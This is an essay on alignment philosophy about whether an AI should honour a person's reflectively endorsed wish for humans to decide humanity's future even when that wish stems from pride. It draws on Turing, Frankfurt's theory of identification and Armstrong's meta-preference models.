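# Knowing That the Wish for Humanity to Author Its Own Future Comes from Pride, and Endorsing It Anyway

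## The wish for human authorship and the charge that it is pride

The wish for human authorship is the wish that humans, not AI systems, decide and bring about humanity's future, even if the results are somewhat worse. A person can have this wish without thinking that AI is dangerous or that people would do the job better. The wish matters to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want, because an AI that serves people's preferences must also respond to the preference that it leave important choices to humans. Critics suspect that the wish comes almost entirely from pride. Some people who have it might agree and, on reflection, still approve of it. Philosophers and alignment researchers disagree considerably about whether such approval is enough to oblige an aligned AI to respect the wish.

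### What the wish is for

A person who says that humans should write their own future may want good results, or want humans to make the decisions, or want humans to get the credit. In ordinary life these usually occur together, so it takes slightly odd cases to distinguish them. Somebody who wanted only good results (people healthy, free, at peace) would hand the work to an AI as soon as the AI was clearly better at it. For humans to decide the future, it must go as it does because people chose it, and would have gone otherwise had they chosen otherwise. A parliament that signs whatever an AI drafts and is praised for the laws gets credit without deciding. If a generation makes its own choices but historians wrongly attribute them all to machines, that generation has decided without getting the credit.

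The wish for human authorship is mainly a wish for humans to decide, and someone who has it will give up some good results for that. Real people's motives are usually more mixed. *Does meaning require authorship?*, for instance, raises the worry that people will become the audience of history, because many of them find meaning in causing things, as a scientist wants to make a discovery rather than read about it. Wanting to cause things differs from wanting to decide, because an AI could leave people plenty of discoveries to make and still choose everything that shapes the century. The scientist may also want credit for the discovery.

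There is some evidence that people care who does a task, apart from how well it is done, though none of it concerns humanity's future as a whole. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans about 940 occupations. In their abstract, reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), they distinguish objections that fade as the technology improves from objections that persist however capable it becomes. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, a summary of the study, the 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30 percent of the occupations as things stood, and for 58 percent when they imagined an AI better and cheaper than a human worker. Even then, they did not accept it for roughly two occupations in five. Some of that resistance may be about wages, which is a concern about outcomes rather than about who does the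 work.

People seem to resist AI making decisions in particular. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered an AI that either enforced moral rules or made moral decisions. The mean preference for the AI was 46.9 when it enforced rules and 34.5 when it made decisions. In the decision-making group, 52 percent wrote that moral situations need a human because they are emotional, subjective and complex, compared with 33 percent in the other group. This is weaker evidence than it looks that people value human authorship for its own sake, because someone who thinks humans handle complexity better is still talking about results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, has a cleaner measure, though on a narrow matter. Respondents said whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control, in items that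 did not mention how well the weapons would perform. Nobody seems to have asked the equivalent question about who should shape the next hundred years.

Until recently hardly anyone had reason to ask whether humans should author their own future, because there was no other candidate. People in many periods believed that their goals came from a divine order, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, but humans still did most of the work of setting and pursuing goals. AI may now be another candidate, and it could take over that role without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they cannot run without human labor and thought. On this account, as AI replaces both, firms and ministries that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that do not, and humans lose influence even though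 no AI has seized power. In the extreme form, people end up unable to meet basic needs. In a milder form, relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose the ability to direct resources toward ends they have chosen. The paper counts this as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two such scenarios, including this one, and objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress. The milder form is more relevant to the wish for human authorship because the results are tolerable but humans no longer make the decisions.

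Attitudes close to the wish are common. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey cited in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), 85 percent of Americans said that AIs should remain subservient to humans. Subservience is a looser demand than authorship, though, because a perfectly subservient AI could still plan the whole century if people told it to.

### The explanation from pride

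In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered a list of objections to the idea that machines can think. The second, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope that there can be none. Turing thought that people rarely put it so openly but that it affected most people who considered the question. They like to believe that humankind is superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to prove it necessarily superior, because then it could never lose its "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not try to refute the objection. He thought consolation was more appropriate, and suggested that it might be found in the transmigration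 of souls.

In 1950, Turing accused people who believed that machines cannot think of holding that belief because it flattered them. Someone who wishes for human authorship can accept that machines think, and plan better than we do, and still want people to run things. The motive Turing described carries over to this wish, but whether it counts against a wish as it counts against a belief is a separate question.

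A year later, Turing (1951) came closer to the wish itself in a BBC talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said that many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they dislike it. Even if we kept the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, he argued, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Humans in that scenario keep the power to decide but lose their rank. Turing added that being overtaken by the pig or the rat would humiliate us in a similar way, but nobody expects that for several million years.

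According to the pride explanation, people want humankind to have high standing and to be seen to have it, and they share in that standing as members. Letting a machine take the lead would lower it, so they want humans to stay in the lead and find respectable reasons afterwards. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) includes a moral version of the charge, that standing in the way of a better AI could look like "parochial" selfishness, and then argues that humans should lead after all.

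If the wish for humanity to author its own future comes from pride, it should grow when someone slights humanity's standing. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group that AI has made human judgment look childish, telling the other half something equally alarming but not insulting about AI, and comparing how much each half would sacrifice to keep humans in charge. The wish should also be stronger in people whose self-respect depends on the abilities that AI is overtaking, a prediction based on Turing's remark about intellectuals.

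Another test is to imagine that an AI will run the century in secret and forge the record so thoroughly that everyone believes humans did it. Anyone who would then stop objecting to the handover wanted the credit. We have to ask beforehand, because people already living inside the forgery would say they had what they wanted, whatever it was. The test shows what a person wants, but not whether pride makes her want it. Someone who rejects the forged history has shown that credit is not her aim, but pride may still be why she wants humans to really decide, as it can drive a climber to refuse a helicopter even when no one would ever find out.

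The existing evidence is suggestive and indirect. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), participants found help from an AI more threatening to the self than help from a human colleague, even when they had asked for it. In *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) studied doctors and medical students and distinguished the threat to their recognition as experts from the threat to their autonomous role in caring for patients. This distinction is close to the one between credit and deciding. Earlier research summarized in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* indicates that threats from AI make people more conscious of being human. The mere presence of an outgroup can have the same effect without any insult, so the experiment above needs its comparison group.

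Wounded self-regard can also fail as an explanation. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people took more responsibility on themselves when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. The researchers measured threat to self-worth as a possible cause, but the type of teammate made no significant difference to how threatened people felt, and people who felt more threatened tended to take less responsibility.

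Motives other than pride could also explain the wish for human authorship. People prefer handmade objects even when these work less well than machine-made ones, and the research reviewed in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) traces this to a sense that the maker is present in the work. Perhaps people feel the same about a civilization. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) argues that the emphasis on human control over AI stems from a model of the self as independent, which is one model among several. There are unflattering explanations for the opposite attitude as well. AI successionists hold that AIs should inherit the future from us, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the appeal of their view to AI builders' wish to be the heroes of their own story and to the sadness of becoming obsolete. If a discreditable motive were enough to refute a view about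 who should author the future, we would have to reject most such views. Nobody has shown that the wish for human authorship comes from pride, either in general or in most people, and the discussion that follows supposes that it does in one person.

### Ana's case

Ana lives at a time when people generally trust an AI that has proved reliable for years in important matters. It offers to plan and carry out humanity's next century, deciding which diseases to end first, how to settle old border quarrels, and what to build and where. Ana believes that it would do this better than any human institution and would accept a refusal, but she prefers that humans do it. She has taken tests like those above and noticed that her wish grows stronger whenever somebody calls human beings obsolete. She would refuse the forged history, so she wants people to decide, not just to appear to have decided. But she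 now sees that she wants this because handing over the lead would hurt her pride in being human. She thinks about this for some weeks and decides to keep the wish.

*On visions of a good future for humanity* asks what goals a superintelligence in control would have to pursue to guarantee people a good future, and what could make them believe that it would. Ana's case assumes satisfactory answers to both questions, so nobody can defend her wish as a sensible precaution. The details of the case also rule out defending it by insisting that her real motive must be something finer than pride.

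Ana's preference that humans plan the century is an object-level preference, a preference about the world or one's own life rather than about one's preferences. When she decides to keep it, she acts on a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how much weight to give them. To endorse a preference is to approve, on reflection, of having it and acting on it. If Ana had wanted to be rid of her wish, she would have disowned it. Her discovery about pride is a debunking explanation, an account of where an attitude came from that is meant to weaken our reason for holding it. A man who discovers that his low opinion of a colleague began in envy has such an explanation, and most people think he should now trust the opinion less.

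### The argument in steps

The case for letting Ana's endorsement settle the matter goes like this:

1. Ana has the wish for human authorship.
2. The wish comes from pride.
3. Ana knows this and, on reflection, endorses the wish.
4. An aligned AI should honor what people reflectively endorse.
5. So an aligned AI should honor Ana's wish.

The conclusion does not depend on step 2. The argument includes that step because a critic expects it to block the conclusion, and the defender claims that it cannot do so once step 3 is accepted. The word "honor" is also ambiguous, since an AI could honor a preference by treating it as one consideration among others or as a limit that it may not cross. If Ana's wish is one consideration among others, the conclusion might change nothing, because a century of better medicine could outweigh the wish. If the wish is a limit, the AI must withdraw its offer.

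Developers already use principles similar to step 4. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company intends for its AI model Claude, counts reliance on the model as acceptable if it is a kind that a person "would endorse on reflection". This is narrower than step 4 because it concerns a person's reliance on an assistant. The same document asks Claude to respect users' decisions about things "within their own life and purview", but humanity's next century is within Ana's purview only as much as it is within everyone's. The reliance principle also depends on what a person would endorse on reflection. Ana has reflected and does endorse her wish, but she might endorse something else under better conditions.

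The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a desire we endorse is our own, whatever caused it. His admirers can accept the first three steps, but step 4 needs further support, because the fact that a desire is truly Ana's does not give anyone else a reason to act on it. Researchers who would build an AI's goals out of people's preferences and meta-preferences accept step 4 in its modest reading, that endorsement adds weight to the wish but other preferences may still outweigh it. Those who trust only idealized endorsement, the endorsement a person would give with more knowledge, time or clarity, find step 3 too weak because a few weeks of thought may not be enough.

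Philosophers who care about reasons also disagree with step 4. They think the AI should be guided by any good reasons for humans to author their future, and that if there are none, Ana's approval does not create them. Defenders of a right to decide also think endorsement is irrelevant, though they may reach a conclusion similar to the argument's. They hold that people are entitled to run their own affairs whether or not they have examined their motives. The difficulty for their view is that others would suffer from Ana's choice, including people whom the AI's medicine would have saved. A debunker disputes step 2, denying that a discreditable origin stops counting once the person has noticed it. Someone might also doubt that anyone could establish step 3, especially if the AI that asks Ana what she endorses has helped form her answer.

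## Frankfurt's view: a desire we stand behind is our own, whatever caused it

A defense of Ana is likely to start with Harry Frankfurt's account of what makes a desire a person's own. He set it out in 1971 in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, credits the paper with reviving the question of when an action or a mental state "belongs" to a person. Frankfurt kept revising his answer for three decades. A late version is in his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2004).

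### Desires about desires

In 1971 Frankfurt asked what makes someone a person. As Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, he was arguing against Peter Strawson, who had defined a person as anything with both mental and physical properties. Frankfurt thought persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will.

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. Someone can have one without feeling anything, without knowing about it, and while wanting something else much more. Many such desires never lead to action. Frankfurt uses the word "will" only for those that do, or that would if the person acted.

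A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to crave the drug but not to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't. In a second-order volition, the person also wants the desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt imagines a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to govern what he does. This man must already have the desire for it to govern him, whereas the doctor may not yet crave the drug.

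Frankfurt's first-order desires are desires to act, but Ana's wish is about the world, so applying his view to her wish requires an action. Suppose everyone votes on the AI's offer. Ana's wish makes her want to vote no, but she also wants to vote yes, because better medicine would save people. She wants the desire to vote no to settle her vote, and this is her second-order volition. A second-order volition is a narrow kind of meta-preference, since people can also want a preference to carry more weight without wanting it to decide what they do.

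Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. All nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons, and adults sometimes can be too. A wanton can plan, wait, and work out the best way to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires prevails. If Ana were a wanton, she would vote according to whichever feeling was stronger that morning and have no view about which one ought to be stronger.

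### Three addicts and Ana

Frankfurt explains the difference between persons and wantons with two drug addicts, and later adds a third. All three have the same physical addiction, and none can resist it.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction and always loses his fight against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain. Frankfurt calls this siding identification. By forming a second-order volition, the addict makes that desire more truly his own and withdraws from the other. He can then meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his, although the craving is in his own head. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but takes no side in it. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would do what he could to renew his craving if it began to fade.

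For Frankfurt, a person's will is free if she is able to have the will she wants. The willing addict's will is not free, because his craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Yet according to Frankfurt he takes the drug freely, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that neither addict controls what he does, but only the willing one expresses himself in doing it. The two cases therefore separate theories that base responsibility on control from theories that base it on self-expression. Frankfurt takes the second view and holds that the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, he supposes that somebody else deliberately made the man an addict, and says that both may then be fully responsible, just as two people who flick separate switches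 at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on.

In the Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt applies the same thought to character as a whole. He thinks that what matters is whether we take responsibility for the character we now have, "not the story of how we came to be" in our present situation. Aristotle, by contrast, held that we are responsible for our characters because we partly made them. For Frankfurt, a person's will is free if it is in harmony with itself, whether that harmony came from causes outside her control or from blind chance.

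Critics find this view too permissive. *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988) lists the main recurring objections. The first is that a person would count as free even if someone else had directly produced her higher-order volition, which seems to make her a puppet. Watson asks whether the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that work well. Some philosophers therefore add a condition about how the desire arose, which Frankfurt's view does not include.

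Ana resembles the willing addict more than the other two. She has made her wish her own, and her pride would probably keep her wanting to vote no even if she disapproved of wanting to. But the addict cannot resist his craving, whereas nothing in Ana's case suggests that she couldn't vote yes if she thought she should. Her will may therefore be free, unlike his.

A more troublesome difference is in the causes. The addict's craving comes from his body chemistry, which isn't a motive he can stand behind or disown, whereas Ana's wish comes from pride, an attitude of her own that she can have a view about. She might stand behind the wish but be ashamed of the pride, as a donor might be glad he gave but sorry he did it to be admired. In the Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt's example of an unfree will is someone who would like to act from warmth and generosity, but whose conduct is driven by an envy he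 disapproves of. Ana is partly in his position if she wants people to decide but wishes that something better than pride made her want it. For the wish to be fully hers in Frankfurt's sense, she has to accept the pride as well, or at least not resist it. Step 3 of the argument for honoring her wish mentions only the wish, not the pride.

### What gives the higher desire its authority?

If Ana's second-order volition makes her wish her own, we can ask what makes that volition her own. If a third-order volition does, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end. If nothing does, the second-order volition is only one more desire, and it's unclear why it should count as hers in a way the others don't. Watson makes this second objection. He says higher-order desires have no special "authority" unless the person identifies with them too, and identification is what they were supposed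 to explain. A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires, indifferent to which of them won. Watson instead appeals to what a person values, as distinct from what she merely desires at any level.

A second-order desire may not always be more authentic than the desire it is about. An exercise in Pomona College course notes on the paper is to think of someone who would be freer if she acted on a desire she wishes she didn't have. An example might be a woman who was raised to believe that ambition is sinful and wishes she had none. Her wish to be rid of her ambition seems less her own than the ambition itself.

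Frankfurt first replied, in the 1971 paper, that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders. On this view, a man who wants to concentrate on his work can properly insist that the question of whether he wants to want that does not arise. This shows where the series stops but hardly why the stopping place has authority, since a stubborn man can refuse further questions as firmly as one who has made such a commitment.

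In a later paper, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt treated identification as a kind of decision and, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, likened it to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures several times and always reached the same total can reasonably stop, because she expects to get the same total again. Similarly, a person can commit herself to a desire without reservation when she expects that more reflection wouldn't change her mind. Ana's weeks of thought are her way of checking. But on Frankfurt's view her question, unlike a sum, has no right answer independent of her checking, so repeated reflection can show only that she keeps reaching the same conclusion.

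In his last reply, Frankfurt no longer relies on a decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he came to rely on a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. Satisfaction is not another desire or act, so it gives her nothing new to identify with. In the Tanner Lectures he connects it with Spinoza's idea of acquiescence to oneself, a willing acceptance of one's motives that need not be enthusiastic and can even be "weary resignation". He also distinguishes this acceptance from pride in one's talents or achievements, so Ana could accept her pride without being proud of it.

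This stops the regress, but a person may offer no resistance because she is worn out or has never looked at her motives. Frankfurt says that identification is largely "the default condition", the state we are in until something disturbs it. If so, a neighbor who shares Ana's wish but has never thought about it may own it as fully as she does. Ana's defender wanted her reflection to make the wish her own. On the later account, reflection has a smaller role. Her discovery about pride might have set her against the wish, and her weeks of thought showed that it hadn't.

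### Whether Ana is wholehearted

Frankfurt calls a person wholehearted when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to move her, and none of her higher-order desires opposes it. She can have other first-order desires. Ana may grieve for the patients the AI would have saved and still be wholehearted, as long as she does not also want the grief to decide her vote. She is ambivalent if she wants the wish to govern her and also wants to be someone who would have put the patients first. In 1971 Frankfurt thought that an unresolved conflict of this kind puts a person in danger of having no second-order volition at all. If that happened to Ana, she would not yet have endorsed anything, whatever she had told her friends.

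We can't tell from Ana's decision to keep the wish whether she is wholehearted, because people often announce a decision in the hope of ending an inner conflict that then continues. We could ask what she would do if a doctor offered a painless treatment that removed only the wish. A wholehearted Ana would refuse it, just as the willing addict would refuse such a treatment for his craving. We could also ask how she would feel if the wish faded by itself after another ten years of good work by the AI. An ambivalent Ana might be relieved, whereas a wholehearted one would feel that she had failed to hold on to it.

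It also matters how she regards the surge in her wish after an insult to humanity. If she has learned to let it pass before she decides anything, she stands behind the wish at its usual strength and regards the increase as an effect of the insult, not as her own. An AI that had to honor only what was hers would need to discount the surge, and it could badly misjudge how much to discount.

In the Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt says that real people are "maddeningly nuanced" and that often only part of a person loves something. To keep the discussion manageable, he stipulates that lovers never waver. He adds that we often misjudge what we care about, because the will is as real as anything outside us and does not depend on what we think it is. Ana's sincere report that she stands behind her wish is therefore evidence that she does, but it could be mistaken.

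Other philosophers doubt that wholeheartedness is worth aiming at. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects that the ideal treats ambivalence and conflict as defects of character, and recommends a humbler picture of the self as multiple and precarious. Moran (2007), in his *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, grants that our desires should not defeat one another, but sees no obvious need for more unity than that. People care about their friends, their tennis and the climate in quite different ways, and these concerns compete without any system. If these critics are right, Ana can stay torn without having failed at anything. People with the wish are also probably more often torn than serene. But it's hard to see how a wish that she only half stands behind could be a limit on the AI rather than one consideration among others. The argument for honoring her wish is strongest if she is wholehearted,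 so I will assume that she is.

### Caring without reasons

A person can be wholehearted about something that doesn't matter to her. Frankfurt's example is an idle wish to flick away a crumb. We are willing for it to move us, but we wouldn't mind if it vanished. To care about something, in his sense, is to want to go on wanting it. Someone who cares sees neglecting the desire as a lapse, and tends to renew it when it fades. Caring thus unifies a person over time, whereas wholeheartedness is harmony at a given moment. Ana's decision to *keep* her wish suggests that she cares about it.

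A critic will ask whether human authorship deserves to matter so much to her. Frankfurt thinks that nothing is important in itself, and argues for this with a regress of his own. A thing is important only if it makes a difference, and the difference must be an important one, since trivial differences don't count. But then we have to explain what makes a difference important, which is the question we began with. He concludes that the regress can end only in what people actually care about. Someone might reply that it could just as well end in things that simply are important, such as relief from agony. Frankfurt rejects this reply, and that explains much of his disagreement with philosophers who believe in reasons independent of what we care about.

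On Frankfurt's view, something can matter to Ana even if she has no reason for it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that something's importance to a person has causes, but "may simply be a brute fact" with no assessment behind it. He says that if he concluded that seeking his children's well-being was not desirable, he would probably still care about it and would not feel alienated from the desire. He also describes a mother who is glad to put her need for a relationship above what is best by a measure she no longer treats as decisive. Ana's position is very similar. She agrees that the AI's century would be better by the usual measures of health and peace, but she declines to choose on that basis.

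In the Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt treats love as the strongest form of caring. By love he means an involuntary concern for something for its own sake, where no substitute would do. Its object can be a person, a group, a tradition or an ideal. Ana's wish fits this account better as devotion to an ideal of people deciding things for themselves than as love of humanity. To love something is to care about its good, and Ana believes that the AI would do more for people's good than they would do for themselves. Unless running their own affairs is a large part of that good, love of humanity would lead her to accept the offer.

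People cannot start or stop loving just by choosing to, and love also limits what they can choose. Frankfurt calls such a limit a volitional necessity: a person has the power and skill to do something, and may even judge that she should, but cannot bring herself to do it. His extreme example comes from David Hume, who remarked that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference breaks no rule of logic, but says that anyone who had it would be crazy and that the choice is unthinkable for the rest of us.

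Addiction, like love, makes some choices impossible, and Frankfurt distinguishes the two by where the power comes from. An unwelcome compulsion acts on the will from outside, and the person gives in because it forces her to. The lover cannot help loving and does not want to be able to help it, so the constraint is her own. According to the encyclopedia notes, Frankfurt regards this inability as the best sign of where a person stands. Ana weighed the offer for weeks, so accepting it was not unthinkable to her as Hume's choice is to us. She might still reach the voting booth, judge once more that yes was the sensible vote, and find that she couldn't cast it. Frankfurt would then say that she had learned what she cares about, while her critic would say that pride had overpowered her. By Frankfurt's test, the critic is right only if some part of her wanted to be free of that pride.

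Moran thinks Frankfurt overstates how little reasons have to do with caring. A man can give his reasons for caring about his work by describing what he finds satisfying in it and how it connects with other things he values, even if those reasons would not compel everyone to care. A friend who asks for them is usually inviting him to explain himself. If someone asked Ana for her reasons, "It's my pride" would explain what produced the wish, but she could probably also say something about why it matters to her that people should argue about a border and settle it badly by themselves. Moran also points out that our inability to care at will proves little, since we cannot believe at will either and yet we reason about our beliefs all the time.

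Frankfurt leaves some room for correction. We may find that two things we love conflict, or that we have misunderstood ourselves or what we love. Ana may picture humanity deliberating together about its future and then learn that, if the AI withdrew, a few ministries and companies would make nearly all the decisions. She might find that she doesn't care about that kind of human control. But Frankfurt holds that once we know as much as possible about ourselves and what we care about, "there is nothing else to get right."

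### From ownership to a claim on others

If all this is correct, Ana's wish is her own and she votes freely. The wish may still be a bad one, because Frankfurt's 1971 paper allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these volitions need no particular kind of basis. The fact that the wish is hers also doesn't oblige anyone else to act on it. The willing addict's craving is his own, but a pharmacist who refuses to supply him does not obviously wrong him.

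Frankfurt never claimed otherwise. He accepts that what other people care about may require them to harm what we love, even when neither side is mistaken. The only options left, he says, may be to separate or "to slug it out". *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* notes that critics often say his work lacks normative foundations, and replies that they tend to miss his aim, which was to understand how people can avoid being passive about what they care about. There is a similar gap even in moral responsibility, the subject to which he applied the account most directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, following Watson, that a person can be accountable for what she did even if it isn't fair for others to hold her accountable. Fairness may also require, for example, that she has the conceptual capacities we expect of a moral agent. Something more is likewise needed for an AI to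 owe anything to Ana's wish.

The missing premise would be something like *an AI that acts on people's behalf should honor the preferences that are their own.* With it, the defender can infer step 4 of the argument, that an aligned AI should honor what people reflectively endorse, from Frankfurt's account.

The best support for the premise begins with the unwilling addict, who craves a drug but disowns the craving. If an AI that looks after him fetches the drug, it gives him what he desires, but most of us would say that it has failed him, because he has disowned that desire. So an AI that acts for people can't treat all their desires alike. It needs to know which ones they stand behind, and Frankfurt's account provides an answer. In the Tanner Lectures he says that a person who disowns a desire gives it no place among her priorities, while a person who identifies with it gives it some place,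 however low. Someone who acts for her, such as a lawyer or an executor, ordinarily follows her priorities rather than his own. If an AI rejected the addict's craving because he disowned it, but also rejected Ana's wish although she stood behind it, it would be respecting people's judgment of their own desires only when it agreed with them.

Frankfurt's view that nothing is important in itself would strengthen this. If he is right, an AI that set aside Ana's wish as unworthy could not appeal to any standard independent of what people care about. It would be imposing the concerns of other people, perhaps its developers.

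But this last point also weakens the defender's case. If all reasons come from what someone cares about, Ana's caring gives reasons only to her. The developers have a reason to make an AI that honors her wish only if that serves something they care about, such as Ana herself or keeping a promise to serve her. A philosopher who believes some reasons don't depend on caring could hold that people owe each other respect whether they care or not, but he must then allow that there may also be such reasons against her wish.

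The example of the addict also supports less than it seems to. It shows that an AI should not serve a desire in a person's name if she has disowned it. A desire must therefore be her own to count at all, but that doesn't settle how much it counts. A lawyer who won't pursue a claim his client has dropped may still refuse one the client insists on. He also has only one client in the matter, while the AI that offers to plan the century would be acting for everyone, including people who stand just as firmly behind their wish for the medicine. Frankfurt's account can establish that Ana's wish and theirs are all genuine, but it gives no way to weigh them against each other.

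## Building an AI's goals from preferences and meta-preferences

Ana wants the better medicine as well as human authorship and can't have all of both, so an AI that acts for her needs to know how much each desire counts. One answer is to let her preferences about her own preferences adjust the weights. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked this out in unusual detail between about 2016 and 2019. He considers one person at a time and leaves combining different people's preferences for a later step, so at this stage the patients who need the medicine count only as far as Ana cares about them.

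The idea has formal precedents from the 1970s. In *Preference among Preferences* (1974), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey considered a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather have the opposite preference. In Jeffrey's theory of decision, people rank propositions, and "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is itself a proposition, so the smoker can rank it too. His two preferences don't contradict each other because they are about different things. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen proposed ranking whole rankings, and used this to describe morality. Ana could rank the ways of running the century by their results, or by how much humans decide, and then say which of these rankings she would rather live by. Her answer would show which outlook she would prefer to have, but not how far an AI should move toward it while she still partly has the other.

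### A bias is what a person disowns

Armstrong's first model is in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post from 2016 at the latest. He wanted an AI to work out what people want by watching them, and saw that behavior alone isn't enough to determine this. In a later interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes a mathematical result from a paper he co-wrote, that an observer can't infer someone's preferences without assuming something about how rational she is, or infer how rational she is without assuming something about her preferences. If Ana votes no, an observer can't tell from the vote alone whether she values human authorship and votes accordingly, or values only results and pride distorts her vote.

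So the early model uses Ana's own view of her motives. The AI starts with her revealed preference, which is the one her behavior suggests, and treats it as the sum of a true preference and a bias. Something counts as a bias only if she regards it as one at some level. For instance, she might disown the influence of worry or prejudice, or want her decisions to be more consistent over time. The AI subtracts the bias to get her true preference.

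Higher levels overrule lower ones, and Armstrong allows three levels above the object level. To show why more than one is necessary, he starts with a joke in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Most of us would prefer not to let an extra option change our choice in this way. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake lets the other slices affect her choice and sees nothing wrong with it, because her third-level preference makes an exception to her second-level preference against choosing that way.

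Ana may need an exception of the same kind. Suppose she generally dislikes acting from pride but, after her weeks of thought, approves of doing so here. Her higher approval overrules the general dislike, so the bias is zero and the AI keeps her whole wish. If she had disowned the wish, the AI would have subtracted all of it. The AI also keeps her neighbor's whole wish, because he has never thought about his motives and so has disowned nothing. Frankfurt's later account has a similar default.

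Because this is all or nothing, a vague second-level wish to be less proud would wipe out a first-level attachment that Ana has had all her life. Armstrong knew that some weighting might be better, since we want to procrastinate less, but not if it means losing our imagination. He said he couldn't yet see how the weighting would work.

### Endorsement as a number

By 2018 Armstrong had made a formal proposal in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. The AI estimates how strongly a person holds each value (its weight) and how far that value endorses or disowns the person's other values. Disowning a value can reduce its weight to zero but can't make it negative. In Armstrong's example, someone who isn't worried about getting fat has no wish to be slim, but doesn't therefore wish to be fat. Likewise, if Ana completely disowned her wish, she would stop minding who decides humanity's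 future, but she wouldn't start wanting the AI to decide it.

Values can also endorse each other in a circle. To prevent them from inflating one another, Armstrong puts the values in some order and goes through them one at a time, using this rule:

*adjusted weight = the larger of zero and (own weight + the sum, over earlier values, of adjusted weight × endorsement)*

No value may endorse itself. Since the order is arbitrary, he repeats the calculation for every possible order and takes the average.

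Suppose that Ana's wish has a weight of 0.3, and that her disapproval of pride has a weight of 0.4 and fully disowns the wish (an endorsement of −1). In the orders where the disapproval comes first, the wish gets the larger of zero and 0.3 − 0.4, which is zero. In the others, the wish comes before the disapproval and keeps its 0.3. The average is 0.15, so half of the wish survives even though her disapproval is stronger. The halving comes from the averaging rather than from anything about Ana, and the averaging appears in a passage that Armstrong told readers they could skip because it contained no real insight.

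### The 2019 agenda

Armstrong's research agenda of June 2019 sets out a fuller procedure, which starts by looking for preferences in people's mental models of small parts of the world. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he gives the example of someone deciding whether to invite a friend to a film, who pictures the film with and without the friend and ignores the rest of the universe. He calls the result a partial preference. He thinks it is better evidence than behavior, which may be irrational, or speech, which may be dishonest.

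At any moment a person has only a few such models in mind. The AI therefore relies on what she would think if someone asked her a short hypothetical question that she could answer without a long briefing. Longer conversations could create new preferences instead of revealing the ones she already has. A suitable question for Ana would be whether she'd rather have people or the AI settle a certain border. The AI weights her answer by how strongly she feels. It then groups similar answers and extends them to cases she hasn't considered.

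Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme or unfamiliar situations, because our concepts may break down there. An AI that runs a whole century is unfamiliar to nearly everyone, so this rule would reduce the weight of many people's wish for human authorship even before anyone considered whether it came from pride. Ana has lived with a reliable AI for years, so perhaps her answer should be discounted less. She may also be entirely sure of what she wants. Armstrong acknowledges that in such cases the uncertainty comes from the procedure rather than the person.

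Next, the AI combines the preferences. Armstrong treats preferences about the world differently from preferences about one's own identity. If someone cares about both poverty and the survival of humanity, Armstrong accepts adding the two preferences together, even if she then works only on whichever does more good. But someone who wants to be generous and also to read interesting books would object to a life in which she never read again, however generous she became. He therefore combines identity preferences using a rule that protects whichever one is least satisfied.

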